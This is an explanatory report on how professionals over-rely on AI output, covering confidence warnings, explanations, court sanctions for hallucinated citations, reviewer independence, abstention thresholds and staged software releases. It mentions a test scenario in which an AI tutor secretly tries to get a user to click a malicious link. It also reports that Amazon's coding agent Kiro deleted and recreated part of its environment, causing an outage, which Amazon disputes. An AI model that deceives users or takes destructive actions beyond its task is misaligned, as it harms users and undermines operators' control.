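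The light may have looked more useful in the study than it would be in practice. The researchers planted errors in ChatGPT's recommendations, so GPT-5.1 was rating mistakes it had not made. In ordinary use, it would be rating its own mistakes and may well give a high rating to a wrong diagnosis it had just made, although the other two models could still rate that diagnosis low.

The trial tested the cues together, so we can't tell whether the light had more effect than the reminder. The gain is an average over six cases, three of which had wrong recommendations. If the whole gain came from those three, doctors scored about 15 points higher on them. If the cues also made doctors doubt sound recommendations, the improvement on the wrong ones was larger, but lower scores on the sound ones offset part of it.

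A confidence signal can work well on one kind of task and be useless on another. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested GPT-5-mini on a varied set of questions. When they paired a right answer with a wrong one, the model's confidence was higher for the right answer about 80% of the time. When the task was to judge whether an AI assistant in a conversation was behaving suspiciously, the figure was about 50%, the same as guessing, so a warning based on low confidence would not help there at any threshold.

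General warnings have had mixed results. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people answered logic questions and estimated quantities from images. Some saw a permanent disclaimer, some saw highlighting on uncertain words in the model's output, and some got advice that implied an answer without stating it. All three reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the test, but they generally didn't make people better at following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. In some conditions, people became more confident after deciding badly.

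### Explanations and evidence

A language model's explanation usually gives reasons to believe its answer rather than an account of how the model arrived at it, so a wrong answer can come with as fluent an explanation as a right one. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on wrong ones.

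A simple model shows how explanations can both help and harm. Suppose someone checks an answer only if

*p* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance she thinks the answer is wrong, *L* is what a mistake would cost and *c* is what the check would cost. The accountant with the foreign flat might put *p* at 10% and *L* at €1,000, so a check is worth up to €100 of her time. If looking up the treaty would take €60 of her time, she will do it. But if a fluent explanation lowers her suspicion to 2%, a check is worth only €20 and she will skip it. A link to the relevant passage might cut the cost of checking to €5, and then she will check in either case.

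The experimental evidence fits this model. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. Checking was also the easier task for the law students in the default judgment study. By contrast, *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. A picture of what influenced a program's diagnosis may not save clinicians much of the work of making the diagnosis themselves.

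In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made checking as easy as they could. They gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI's verdict, its certainty as a percentage and two documents the AI had used. Half the verdicts were wrong. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw why the AI was more or less certain. Participants had up to five minutes per claim to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

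The documents opened inside the same window, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. Only three people never opened any. Participants named the documents as a basis for their decisions more often than anything else on the screen. In the earlier experiment with links to outside websites, people clicked on at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time.

Participants used the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong. The type of explanation made no significant difference to either figure, but it did affect how much people read. In the group with no written explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. Some people evidently used the explanation in place of the documents. Others used both and found places where the explanation was wrong about a document.

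All three groups had the documents, so the study can't show how much the documents reduced over-reliance. Participants could also choose "do more research" without having to do any. A professional would have to find time for the research, and so might accept more than 35.7% of wrong verdicts.

Evidence can mislead people too. When Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources, some participants took the presence of statistics as a sign that a document was reliable. Explanations and sources can also make people less willing to ask follow-up questions, according to *Is That Clear?* (2026).

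### Splitting up the task

Another approach changes what the person has to do. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested two ways of helping people answer the questions on which GPT-5-mini had the lowest confidence. In one, people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, and then gave their own. In the other, the model split the question into about nine smaller ones, gave people its low-confidence ones to answer, and combined all the responses into a final answer. The participants were not specialists, and the main comparison covers 122 questions.

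| Questions | Unaided people | Shown the top two answers | Smaller questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (46) | 43.5% | 60.9% | 35.8% |
| AI wrong (76) | 19.3% | 24.6% | 20.5% |
| All (122) | 28.4% | 38.3% | 26.3% |

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues found that seeing two AI answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right. When it was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. People adopted a suggestion in 61% of the cases where the AI was wrong, and they tended to favour the first suggestion even when the second was correct. The researchers conclude that seeing the AI's answers led to over-reliance.

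The figures support a weaker conclusion, that the design helped people recognise right answers but did not clearly help them catch wrong ones. On the questions the AI got wrong, people who saw its answers did no worse than people who didn't, perhaps because few could answer those questions anyway. Judging by their confidence intervals, the difference between the two gains could also be due to chance.

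The smaller questions produced no such asymmetry, but they didn't improve accuracy on either set. The paper attributes the lack of asymmetry to people answering without seeing the AI's answers. However, it describes an interface that showed the AI's proposed answers, so the experiment is weak evidence for hiding them.

The averages hide large differences between tasks, though some of these differences are based on only a handful of questions. Splitting helped with questions that required several separate look-ups, because people could search for each fact in turn. It did badly on graduate-level science, where the parts of a problem depend on each other. It failed on every conversation in which people had to judge whether an AI was behaving suspiciously. In one, an AI tutor chatting with a user about gardening was secretly trying to get them to click a malicious link. The model split the conversation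 into ten questions about weeds, groundcover and keeping cats away, and none about whether the tutor was trustworthy.

The same thing could happen at work if the AI decides how to divide the job. A chatbot might split the accountant's problem into the exchange rate, the filing deadline and the percentage in the treaty article, and leave out whether the article covers rent. She could answer every part correctly and still file an incorrect return. A specialist's checklist would be safer, because someone who knows the field has decided what to ask.

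### Warnings that depend on the user

To counter professional domain drift into fields that a user can't judge, Yang and Ma propose giving the model a profile of the user's strong, mixed and weak fields. The model would answer directly in strong fields. In weak fields, it would state its uncertainty and point out that the question is outside the user's expertise. In mixed fields, it would compare the question with the profile before deciding how much to warn. It is also meant to detect when a question doesn't fit the user's declared expertise.

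Their pilot gave models multiple-choice exam questions with one of two invented profiles. When the profile described a researcher in language technology, warnings appeared on 1 of 30 computing questions, all 30 medical and legal questions, and 27 of 30 humanities questions. When it described a literature professor, warnings appeared on all 30 computing questions and none of the humanities questions. The first profile gave similar results on four models, so current models can follow such instructions.

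The results for mixed fields are less reassuring. The language researcher got warnings on 22 of 30 psychology questions, but only 4 of 30 in formal logic and 1 of 30 in econometrics. Yang and Ma interpret this as sensitivity to how closely each question matches the user's background. But they designed the scheme mainly for mixed fields, and it rarely gave a warning in two of the three. International tax would probably be a mixed field for the accountant, so she might not have seen a warning either.

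The pilot measured when warnings appeared, but not whether they improved people's decisions. The warnings also depend mostly on the field, so a user in a field she knows poorly will see them on right and wrong answers alike. They might lead her to call a specialist, but she can't use them to work out which answer to doubt. A professional who misjudges the limits of her knowledge will probably also misjudge them when writing her profile.

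A different scheme adapts to how much the user trusts the AI. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), which involved real users, an assistant based on Llama 3.1 gave low-trust users reasons to accept its answer and high-trust users reasons to doubt it. With the adjustment, under-reliance in the low-trust group was 44.4%, rather than 65.1% without it, and over-reliance in the high-trust group was 42.4%, rather than 56.4%. But the adjustment depends on trust rather than on whether the answer is right, so high-trust users will also get arguments against correct answers.

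### What the safeguards cost

The extra time can be modest. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered first took about a minute longer per case than the others, who took ten and a half minutes. That difference could be due to chance, but among doctors who followed the instructions it was a minute and a half and statistically significant. Forcing adds proportionally more time to quick tasks. A 30-second wait before each of 100 short decisions would add 50 minutes.

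People may also dislike designs that help them catch errors. In the meal experiment, participants who liked and trusted the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between how well a design works and how acceptable people find it. The evidence is mostly that correlation, because average ratings for liking and trust were only slightly lower under forcing, and only the complexity rating clearly differed. In the writing experiment, people rated doing both exercises as most helpful, although it worked no better than the other options.

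Some people may also benefit more than others. In the meal experiment, forcing helped everyone spot the right ingredient more often when the AI was wrong. But only people who enjoy demanding mental work became significantly better at the whole task, which included choosing a substitute.

Professionals may learn to ignore warnings after many false alarms, as operators did in early automation research. *Who Does What?* notes such "alert fatigue" among physicians. Experiments can hide this problem because their AIs are wrong so often. Suppose a warning light catches 90% of wrong answers but also flags 10% of right ones. If half of 100 answers are wrong, as in the trial with 72 physicians, the light flags 45 wrong answers and 5 right ones. If only two in 100 are wrong, it flags an average of 1.8 wrong answers and 9.8 right ones, so more than five in six warnings are false. The physicians in the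 trial also saw only six cases in about 75 minutes, too few to form a habit of ignoring warnings.

Firms can limit these costs by adding friction only in certain cases, which *Who Does What?* calls "selective frictions". Neither the user's own sense of difficulty nor the model's confidence is a safe trigger, because both can be wrong on the same case. A firm could instead use a plain feature of the work, such as foreign income on a tax return, and require a written answer before anyone opens the chatbot. The accountant would have had nothing to write, which might have led her to consult a specialist.

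## What checks do courts, professional bodies and journals require, and do they work?

Courts and professional bodies rely mainly on a named person who signs the work and is responsible for it. A lawyer who files a document in an American federal trial court certifies under Rule 11 that she has made a reasonable inquiry into the law. Journals put a similar duty on authors. Law is the easiest field in which to see how well this works, because a judge who finds a false citation may write a public decision about it, while there is no such public ruling on an accountant's citation of a treaty article.

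### How a false citation comes to light

Opposing lawyers have the strongest reason to look up a citation, since exposing a false one helps them win. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, the plaintiff's lawyers used ChatGPT for legal research in a personal injury suit against the airline Avianca. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* reports that they blamed a research subscription that gave them limited access to federal decisions. Avianca's lawyers listed seven decisions they couldn't find. One of the plaintiff's lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether one of these was real, and it had answered yes. When challenged, the plaintiff's lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty and made them write to the judges named on the invented opinions.

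If the opponent misses a false citation, a judge or law clerk may look it up. The *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) from Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, describes 19 American matters from the courts' own orders. In one, a lawyer didn't admit using AI until the judge questioned him in court. In another, an appeals court ordered a lawyer to produce a decision she had cited, and she couldn't.

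These checks can be slow, and sometimes they fail. In *Doiban*, an Oregon appeal, the opposing side pointed out the problem in April 2025. The lawyer ignored it in his reply and addressed it only when judges questioned him that November. In a Mississippi contract dispute, lawyers on both sides filed invented cases. In the Georgia divorce case, a judge signed an order that cited the invented decisions.

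Checking that a cited case exists catches only the crudest errors. A California lawyer had ChatGPT "enhance" his draft, then checked the result with other AI tools. Most of the cases in his opening brief were real, but 21 of its 23 quotations from them were fabricated. Other fabrications concern the evidence. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer over a murder appeal in which ChatGPT had made up police testimony, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

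### What Charlotin's database counts

Charlotin's database lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Entries may record warnings as well as fines. It leaves out false citations that nobody caught or that never led to a written decision.

The worldwide total rose from about 712 in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) to 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). When Vaquill downloaded the data in October 2026, 885 of the 1,492 American entries involved people who represented themselves and 587 involved a lawyer.

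| Year of decision | US decisions involving a lawyer |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to about 10 October | 361 |

These figures from Vaquill are reasonably consistent. They add up to 586, one short of 587, and one row in the download has no date. They are harder to reconcile with an independent count. *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, a Stanford analysis by Pfefferkorn, found 114 such cases in the database in October 2025, while Vaquill counts 225 up to the end of that year. Apart from small differences in definition, the other 111 must be decisions from the last 12 weeks of 2025 or older ones that Charlotin added later.

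Late additions matter because the most recent counts are falling. Robert reports that the worldwide count, which includes people without lawyers, fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter's count was 117 with more than five weeks left, which would put the full quarter at about 200 if the pace held. Charlotin largely credits better AI models for the decline, and doesn't think hallucinations are a major problem for the courts.

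Some of that fall will probably disappear as older decisions are added to the database. It grew by 150 entries between 10 October and 23 November, but only 117 of all its entries dated from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were older decisions. The third quarter would need 86 more entries to match the first, and the first would be gaining late entries too. A real decline therefore seems likely, though smaller than the current figures show.

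A decline in the count would also reflect what courts wrote, often about documents from many months earlier. The Oregon brief in *Doiban* dates from April 2025 at the latest, but the decision came in March 2026. If newer tools invent fewer cases but still misdescribe real ones, the count could fall further while many errors go unnoticed.

### Sanctions in Oregon and the Sixth Circuit

Courts in Oregon have come close to setting standard fines for fabricated citations and quotations. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal judge found that briefs cited 15 nonexistent cases and attributed fabricated quotations to eight real authorities. The penalty was $15,500, based on $500 for each fake case and $1,000 for each fake quotation. The lawyers had filed amended briefs that deleted the fakes but kept the statements of law that the fakes were supposed to support, which the judge called a "coverup".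 In March 2026 the court added $94,704 in legal fees. It had also dismissed the claims permanently, so the errors harmed the clients as well as the lawyers.

At the same rates, the penalty in *Doiban* would have been at least $16,500 for 15 fake cases and nine fake quotations. The Oregon Court of Appeals limited it to $10,000, partly because the lawyer had explained himself and adopted new procedures.

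In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, punished two lawyers who had filed more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact and refused to answer its questions about them. The judges fined them $15,000 each and made them pay the other side's fees and twice its costs, writing that "smaller fines have plainly been inadequate". The court never established whether AI was involved.

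The lawyer in the second case, *United States v. Farris*, behaved far better. He promptly admitted that he had drafted his briefs with CoCounsel, a research tool sold to lawyers. Every case he cited was real, but the briefs contained three invented quotations and misstated what two cases decided. He had relied on "staff" to supervise the AI's output. The court removed him from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and sent its opinion to the Kentucky bar.

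None of these courts needed a new law, because lawyers already had a duty to read the authorities they cite. The Fifth Circuit considered a rule on AI certification but decided that existing rules were enough. Other courts have gone further. A federal district in Texas tells lawyers who use generative AI to verify what it produces. According to UNC Law Library, one southern state has amended its court rules so that filings must verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Such a certificate might prompt a lawyer to check just before filing, and it makes a false assurance easier to punish. But Pfefferkorn expects some lawyers to sign and file hallucinations anyway, and no one seems to have compared error rates in courts with and without such a rule.

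### Do sanctions deter?

Some judges doubt that the penalties they impose are working. A federal judge in Alabama wrote that reprimands and modest fines weren't deterring lawyers, and the Sixth Circuit later complained about small fines. But judges see only the lawyers whom sanctions failed to deter, so they can't tell from experience how many others began checking AI output.

The rising count doesn't settle the matter either. The number of decisions depends roughly on three things multiplied together:

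decisions = AI-assisted filings × share with a surviving error × share of those that a court catches and writes about.

Suppose AI use triples, lawyers take enough extra care to halve the share of AI-assisted filings with an error, and courts catch twice as large a share of the errors. The number of decisions identifying such errors would then triple (3 × ½ × 2) despite the extra care. A fall in that number would be just as ambiguous, since better models could cause it even if lawyers checked less.

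An audit could separate these explanations. Every quarter, researchers would use the same method to check every citation in a random sample of filings, whether or not anyone had challenged them. The resulting error rate wouldn't depend on how alert opponents and judges were. Comparing the audit with the database would show what share of errors courts catch, and filings from before ChatGPT would give a baseline for human error. Researchers would also need to know how many of the sampled filings involved AI, and how often that year's tools make errors on a fixed set of research questions. The part of any change in the error rate that better tools couldn't explain would be a rough measure of carelessness. To test deterrence, researchers could compare courts before and after a severe local sanction with courts that had none.

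Simple arithmetic suggests that small fines give lawyers little reason to check citations. Suppose checking one citation takes $50 worth of a lawyer's time, her tool invents 2% of its citations, and half of those are discovered. At Oregon's fine of $500 per invented citation, each unchecked citation would cost her an average of $5 (0.02 × 0.5 × $500). The total bill in *Couvrette* came to about $4,800 for each fake case or misquoted authority, which would raise that average to $48, almost as much as checking costs. If a better tool invented only 0.2% of its citations, the penalty would have to be ten times as large to have the same effect.

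Actual penalties are mostly at the low end. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158, with a median of $3,000, and a professional sanction in 116. The calculation leaves out embarrassment, lost clients and suspension, which lawyers also fear.

Penalties can't deter people who don't know they are taking a risk. In many of the cases Pfefferkorn studied, the lawyer hadn't understood that AI tools make things up. The programmer Simon Willison hoped in 2023 that the publicity around *Mata* would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake. In *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025), he called that hope naive.

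Knowing the risk doesn't always prevent errors either. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa (2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who chaired the AI subcommittee of a firm that had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. His opponents told the court that his brief contained fabricated quotations. The next day, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases in place.

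Courts often base the penalty on what a lawyer does after someone finds the error. The Fifth Circuit fined one lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had accepted responsibility. The Ninth Circuit suspended two others for six months, mainly for repeatedly failing to be candid about AI. This approach encourages lawyers to admit errors, which helps stop the errors from spreading, but it does less to make them check their work beforehand.

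Making lawyers who file false citations pay the other side's costs gives opposing lawyers a reason to check for them. A federal judge in New York ordered one lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Colleagues who repair "workslop" and researchers who spend an hour checking someone else's dubious reference get no comparable compensation.

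### Who gets caught

Pfefferkorn looked up the firms behind the filings in the 114 cases. Of 129 firms and government offices, half were solo practices and another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers. The filing came from the plaintiff's side in 56% of cases and from the defence in 31%. The AI tool was identified in only 34 cases, 18 of which involved ChatGPT.

The figures don't establish that small firms are more careless, because they leave out how many filings each kind of firm makes and how many involve AI. Small practices may file more of the documents that end up in such disputes. Large firms may make as many errors but catch more of them internally, because they can pay someone to check citations. Pfefferkorn emphasises heavy caseloads and limited support, which would make AI attractive and checking difficult.

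British figures have the same limitation. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) attributes 64% of 100 confirmed or suspected incidents to people without lawyers and 18% to lawyers or their firms, but warns that these are not error rates.

### What the solicitors' regulator asks of supervisors

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, updated its guidance *Effective supervision* in June 2026. The section on AI is three sentences long. In it, the SRA asks firms to consider what effective supervision of AI-assisted work looks like in practice, and to make sure that the output gets "appropriate human review, scrutiny and professional judgement". An authorised person must keep ultimate responsibility. The guidance creates no new standards, and the AI section doesn't specify how much a supervisor should check.

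The general advice is more useful. Supervisors should review more of the work when it is risky, calls for judgment or comes from someone inexperienced. If they review only a sample, it should include work that nobody asked them to look at. This matters with AI because people who don't notice a mistake won't bring it to their supervisor.

One of the SRA's fictional case studies describes a failure that could easily happen with a chatbot. Six paralegals use a detailed template to advise clients on new leases. The developer changes its standard terms, but the template stays the same, and the paralegals don't realise they are also supposed to read the leases. The partner in charge never samples their work, so the error continues for more than five years.

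In another example, a solicitor with her own caseload supervises ten paralegals and looks at their work every few months. The SRA says it would not consider this supervision effective. If AI doubles what the paralegals produce and she has no more time to review it, the share she sees will fall by half. A firm that buys a tool to extend what its junior staff can do may therefore also need to pay for more senior staff time to review their work.

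Two months later the regulator, the SRA, issued a formal warning, *Misuse of AI* (2026). It told solicitors to make sure that every case they cite is genuine, relevant and verifiable, and said that relying on AI would not be a suitable defence. The SRA had received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the New Law Journal. In *Cork v Smith*, a case the SRA cites, a junior associate had delegated the "entire thinking process" to AI, in the words quoted by the law firm DWF. It is too early to tell whether the guidance has changed what supervisors do.

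### Why a second reviewer adds less than expected

Firms often respond to an error by adding another reviewer. If each reviewer misses 20% of errors and the second works independently of the first, the two together miss 4%. But the second may share the first's blind spots or defer to her, and then they will miss more than that.

Now suppose that the second reviewer follows the first half the time. Of the 20 errors in every 100 that the first one missed, she then accepts 10 without checking. She examines the other 10 and misses 2, which leaves 12. In general, if each reviewer misses a share *m* and the second follows the first with probability *f*, the share that gets past both is

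*m* × [*f* + (1 − *f*) × *m*].

With *m* at 20%, this rises from 4% when *f* is zero to 20% when the second reviewer always follows.

Reviewers may also be less careful if they know that someone else will check. If *m* rises to 30% for that reason and *f* is still a half, the pair misses 19.5%, which is hardly better than one careful person working alone.

In several American cases, the second person checked almost nothing. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a lawyer at one firm used AI tools to write an outline, and lawyers at a second firm built it into a brief without checking it. About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong. In Wyoming, two lawyers signed motions they hadn't reviewed. Eight of the nine cases cited in the motions didn't exist, and the judge fined the two lawyers $1,000 each.

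A correction by the same people who made the error isn't an independent check. Masnick (2026) reports that lawyers for an American anti-pornography group replaced a brief containing fake cases with a corrected version that contained more of them. According to the legal directory Chambers, the British law firm Pinsent Masons drew criticism for false references and then for an explanatory letter, written with AI, that was also wrong.

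A firm can make a second review more independent by giving the reviewer a different task. The reviewer could start from a list of the cited cases, write down what each one decided, and only then compare her notes with the brief. This takes more work than reading the brief, so firms might reserve it for the citations the argument depends on. Opposing lawyers already work in roughly this way, and they also want to find mistakes.

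### Journals and conferences

A scientific paper has no opposing side to check its references, and its reviewers are usually unpaid volunteers with little to gain from opening each one. If three reviewers each independently missed 20% of invented references, fewer than one in a hundred would survive. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 85% survive in biology preprints. Adding a fourth reviewer would change very little if that reviewer didn't open the references either.

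Zhao and colleagues conservatively estimate that papers in the four collections they studied gained 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025. This figure isn't directly comparable with the few hundred court decisions, because it is an estimate of all errors rather than a count of documents in which someone caught one. The scientific estimate is more informative because it comes from an audit of papers whether or not anyone had complained about them, and court filings have had no such audit. This approach also partly avoids the problem with Pfefferkorn's figures. Zhao and colleagues found that hallucinated citations were especially common among small and early-career teams of authors, so lack of help may be part of the explanation in both fields.

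Publishers have relied heavily on disclosure. The organisers of ICLR, a leading AI conference, announced in August 2025 that authors must disclose any use of a language model and take responsibility for the result, and that papers breaking the rules could be rejected. Reviewers can learn from a disclosure that a paper may contain a particular kind of error, but not where to look. Once most authors use AI, disclosure does little to help reviewers decide which papers to check. It may even mislead them if careful authors report their AI use more often than careless ones do.

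Checking the references directly is more promising, because software can do the first pass and a person can then examine the mismatches. The software shouldn't reject papers by itself, though, given how many false alarms Xu and colleagues found.

Topaz's audit found that publishers have rarely acted after publication, and their penalties are weaker than those of courts. A court can strike out a document, fine the person who signed it and make that person pay for the trouble it caused. A journal can reject, correct or retract a paper, but much of the burden of a retraction falls on the journal itself.

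Most professional work resembles the journals' situation more than the courts'. An accountant's tax return, for example, isn't read by an opponent who wants to prove it wrong, unless an inspector happens to pick it. Law's record of catching errors probably makes the signature look like a more effective check than it is, because in court the other side also has reason to look for errors.

### Signing without time to check

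A signature is a poor check if the signer has no real chance of finding the mistake. At ten minutes a citation, checking the 27 in the *Lacey* brief would take four and a half hours, which could easily use up the time AI had saved. Checking also requires access to the sources, which the lawyers in *Mata* said they lacked. On this view, when an employer sets an impossible workload, requiring a signature only determines who gets blamed for mistakes.

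The usual argument for requiring a named signer is that someone has to answer for the work, and an AI system can't. The SRA points out that AI has no separate legal personality. Without a named signer, everyone involved could blame someone else, as people already try to do. A Colorado lawyer, for example, falsely blamed an intern for fake cases he had found through ChatGPT. A signer can also hold a document back, and has good reason to do so if she will face the consequences.

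That reply shows that a signer is necessary, but not that one is sufficient. The two positions are compatible if responsibility also extends to whoever controls the signer's time. The SRA takes roughly this position in a case study of a firm that has junior staff do high-risk work and checks only a small sample of it because there is too much to read. It says the firm should "resource its supervision accordingly". In *Lacey*, the two firms owed $31,100 and no individual lawyer paid a penalty. The Delaware court instead spared the firm and ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 himself. Penalising firms gives them more reason to pay for checking time, while penalising individual lawyers gives them more reason to use it.

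Neither approach helps lawyers who practise alone much, because they are their own employers. These lawyers made up half of Pfefferkorn's sample, and they may gain more from affordable access to case law and from tools that show the cited passage beside the claim. Pfefferkorn also wants companies that sell legal AI to stop overselling it, because some buyers took promises of reliability at face value.

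A professional who can't check a piece of work can still refuse to sign it. The Solicitors Regulation Authority expects solicitors to be able to say when work is beyond them and to know when to consult an expert. A similar duty would have protected the accountant's client only if the accountant had noticed that someone else needed to advise on the rent from a foreign flat.

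## How is AI-assisted work monitored, stopped or recalled?

To deal with an AI tool's errors, a firm can set the tool to withhold doubtful answers, test work before releasing it, audit work in progress, halt the work if an audit finds problems, and recall work it has already sent out. Most of these measures can work even if the person who used the tool noticed nothing wrong, whereas sign-off depends on one person noticing the problem.

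### Withholding doubtful answers

An AI tool abstains when it declines to answer a question and leaves it to a person. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to a 1970 paper by Chow, who worked out when it is better to reject a case than to risk a mistake. The usual method is to give each answer a confidence score and release only those above a threshold.

Two numbers describe the result. Coverage is the share of questions that the tool answers, and the error rate among answered cases is the share of those answers that are wrong. If a tool faces *N* questions, gets *C* right, gets *E* wrong and declines the rest, then

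coverage = (*C* + *E*) / *N*

error rate among answered cases = *E* / (*C* + *E*).

A stricter threshold usually lowers the error rate, but it also lowers coverage. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) measured this on science questions with Qwen-7B, a small open model that scored its confidence by checking its own answers. The table scales two results to 1,000 questions.

| Threshold | Coverage | Error rate among answered cases | Right answers | Wrong answers | Left to a person |
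|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 80% | 27.1% | 583 | 217 | 200 |
| Stricter | 46.3% | 10% | 417 | 46 | 537 |

The stricter threshold blocks 171 more wrong answers but also 166 more right ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the two settings are almost equally useful (583 − 217 = 366 and 417 − 46 = 371). If a wrong answer does three times as much harm, the looser setting is worse than having no tool (583 − 3 × 217 = −68), while the stricter one is still well worth having (417 − 3 × 46 = 279).

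The same reasoning shows where to put the threshold. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives a tool 1 − τ points for a right answer, takes away τ points for a wrong one and awards nothing for abstaining. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p*(1 − τ) − (1 − *p*)τ = *p* − τ,

so the tool should answer only when *p* is greater than τ. When a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, τ is 0.75.

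This works only if the tool's confidence is well calibrated. With an overconfident tool, a threshold of 90% might release answers that are right only 80% of the time. A firm would do better to test different thresholds on past cases with known answers, then choose the one that lets the tool answer the most questions while keeping errors below an agreed limit. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) calls this choice the central calibration problem. The firm should also test each kind of case separately, because a tool that meets a 5% limit overall may still get a fifth of foreign-income questions wrong.

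The best confidence score varies with the task. Qwen-7B could answer 46.3% of the science questions at a 10% error rate by checking its own answers, but only 0.9% with a score based on the average probability of the words in its answer. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, a different probability score let the model answer far more questions at low error rates than self-checking did. Current commercial models make far fewer mistakes on such questions, so the size of these error rates is a poor guide to today's products.

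Vendors can make a tool look accurate by quoting its error rate without its coverage, which is the share of questions it answers. A tool that answers only the easiest tenth of questions will rarely be wrong. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore compares methods' error rates at the same coverage. A firm choosing between two products could do the same.

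Abstention also leaves people with mostly the hard questions, which take longer than average and need more expertise. The wrong answers that remain are ones the tool gave with high confidence, and users who know that it withholds doubtful answers may be more inclined to trust them. Abstention would have protected the accountant with the foreign flat only if the chatbot's confidence had been low on her question.

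### Tests, small releases and approvals

Software firms have the most experience of checking finished work before releasing it. Their systems can run automated tests on every change and block any change that fails. Many firms then use a staged rollout, in which a small share of customers gets the new version first. If nothing goes wrong, the firm gradually extends it to everyone else.

When a change is released in stages, the first group of users has to be small enough to limit the damage and large enough to reveal a fault. Suppose an online shop takes 10,000 orders an hour, and a faulty change makes 5% of them fail. If every customer gets the change at once, 500 orders will fail in the first hour. If 1% of customers get it, about five will fail. The shop would still notice, because it normally loses one order in 200, which is only one every two hours in a group that small. But if the change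 made only one more order in 200 fail, the group would have about one failure an hour, and the shop might need most of a day to notice.

Amazon's response to its outages in early 2026 shows what a firm can do when such controls fail, although the company disputes much of the story. In March its website and shopping app went down for nearly six hours because of an erroneous "software code deployment". A briefing note to staff described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each fault affected many customers or systems. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the characteristics of these incidents and said that safeguards for new uses of AI were "not yet fully established", according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). The Financial Times, in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related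 outages*, reported that the note also introduced a requirement for junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer to sign off on any AI-assisted change.

Amazon told Fortune (2026) that only one of the incidents was related to AI, that none involved AI-written code, and that junior and mid-level engineers did not need this sign-off. This conflicts with the reported note, and the public evidence doesn't show which is right. Tech Brew (2026) describes a similar dispute over a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services in December 2025. The Financial Times had reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, caused the outage by deleting and recreating part of the environment it was working in, but Amazon blamed people.

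Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that Amazon attributed the one AI-related incident in March to an engineer acting on inaccurate information. If that information came from an AI tool, the engineer over-relied on AI even though no AI wrote the code. An approval rule covering only AI-written code would have missed the change.

A rule that senior engineers must review all AI-assisted changes would be broader, but it would depend on engineers saying when they have used AI. As engineers use AI for more of their work, the rule would come to cover nearly every change. If ten engineers each submitted six changes a day and each review took 20 minutes, the reviews would take 20 hours a day. The senior engineers would have to skim, and their approval would be as weak a check as a lawyer's signature on a court brief the lawyer hasn't read. A rule based on how much damage a change could do would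 use their time better and would also cover dangerous changes made without AI.

Staged release is harder with professional advice, because errors in a tax return don't show up within the hour. A firm can still start small. It might run a new tool on 50 foreign-property cases that a specialist also handles without seeing the tool's answers, then compare their answers. This would take the specialist's time, but it would expose a bad tool before hundreds of clients depended on it.

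### Random audits

Once a tool is in regular use, a firm can check a random sample of finished documents. If 2% of a large number of documents are wrong, the chance of finding no errors in *n* random checks is 0.98ⁿ. This first falls below 5% at 149 checks, so the firm needs that many to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

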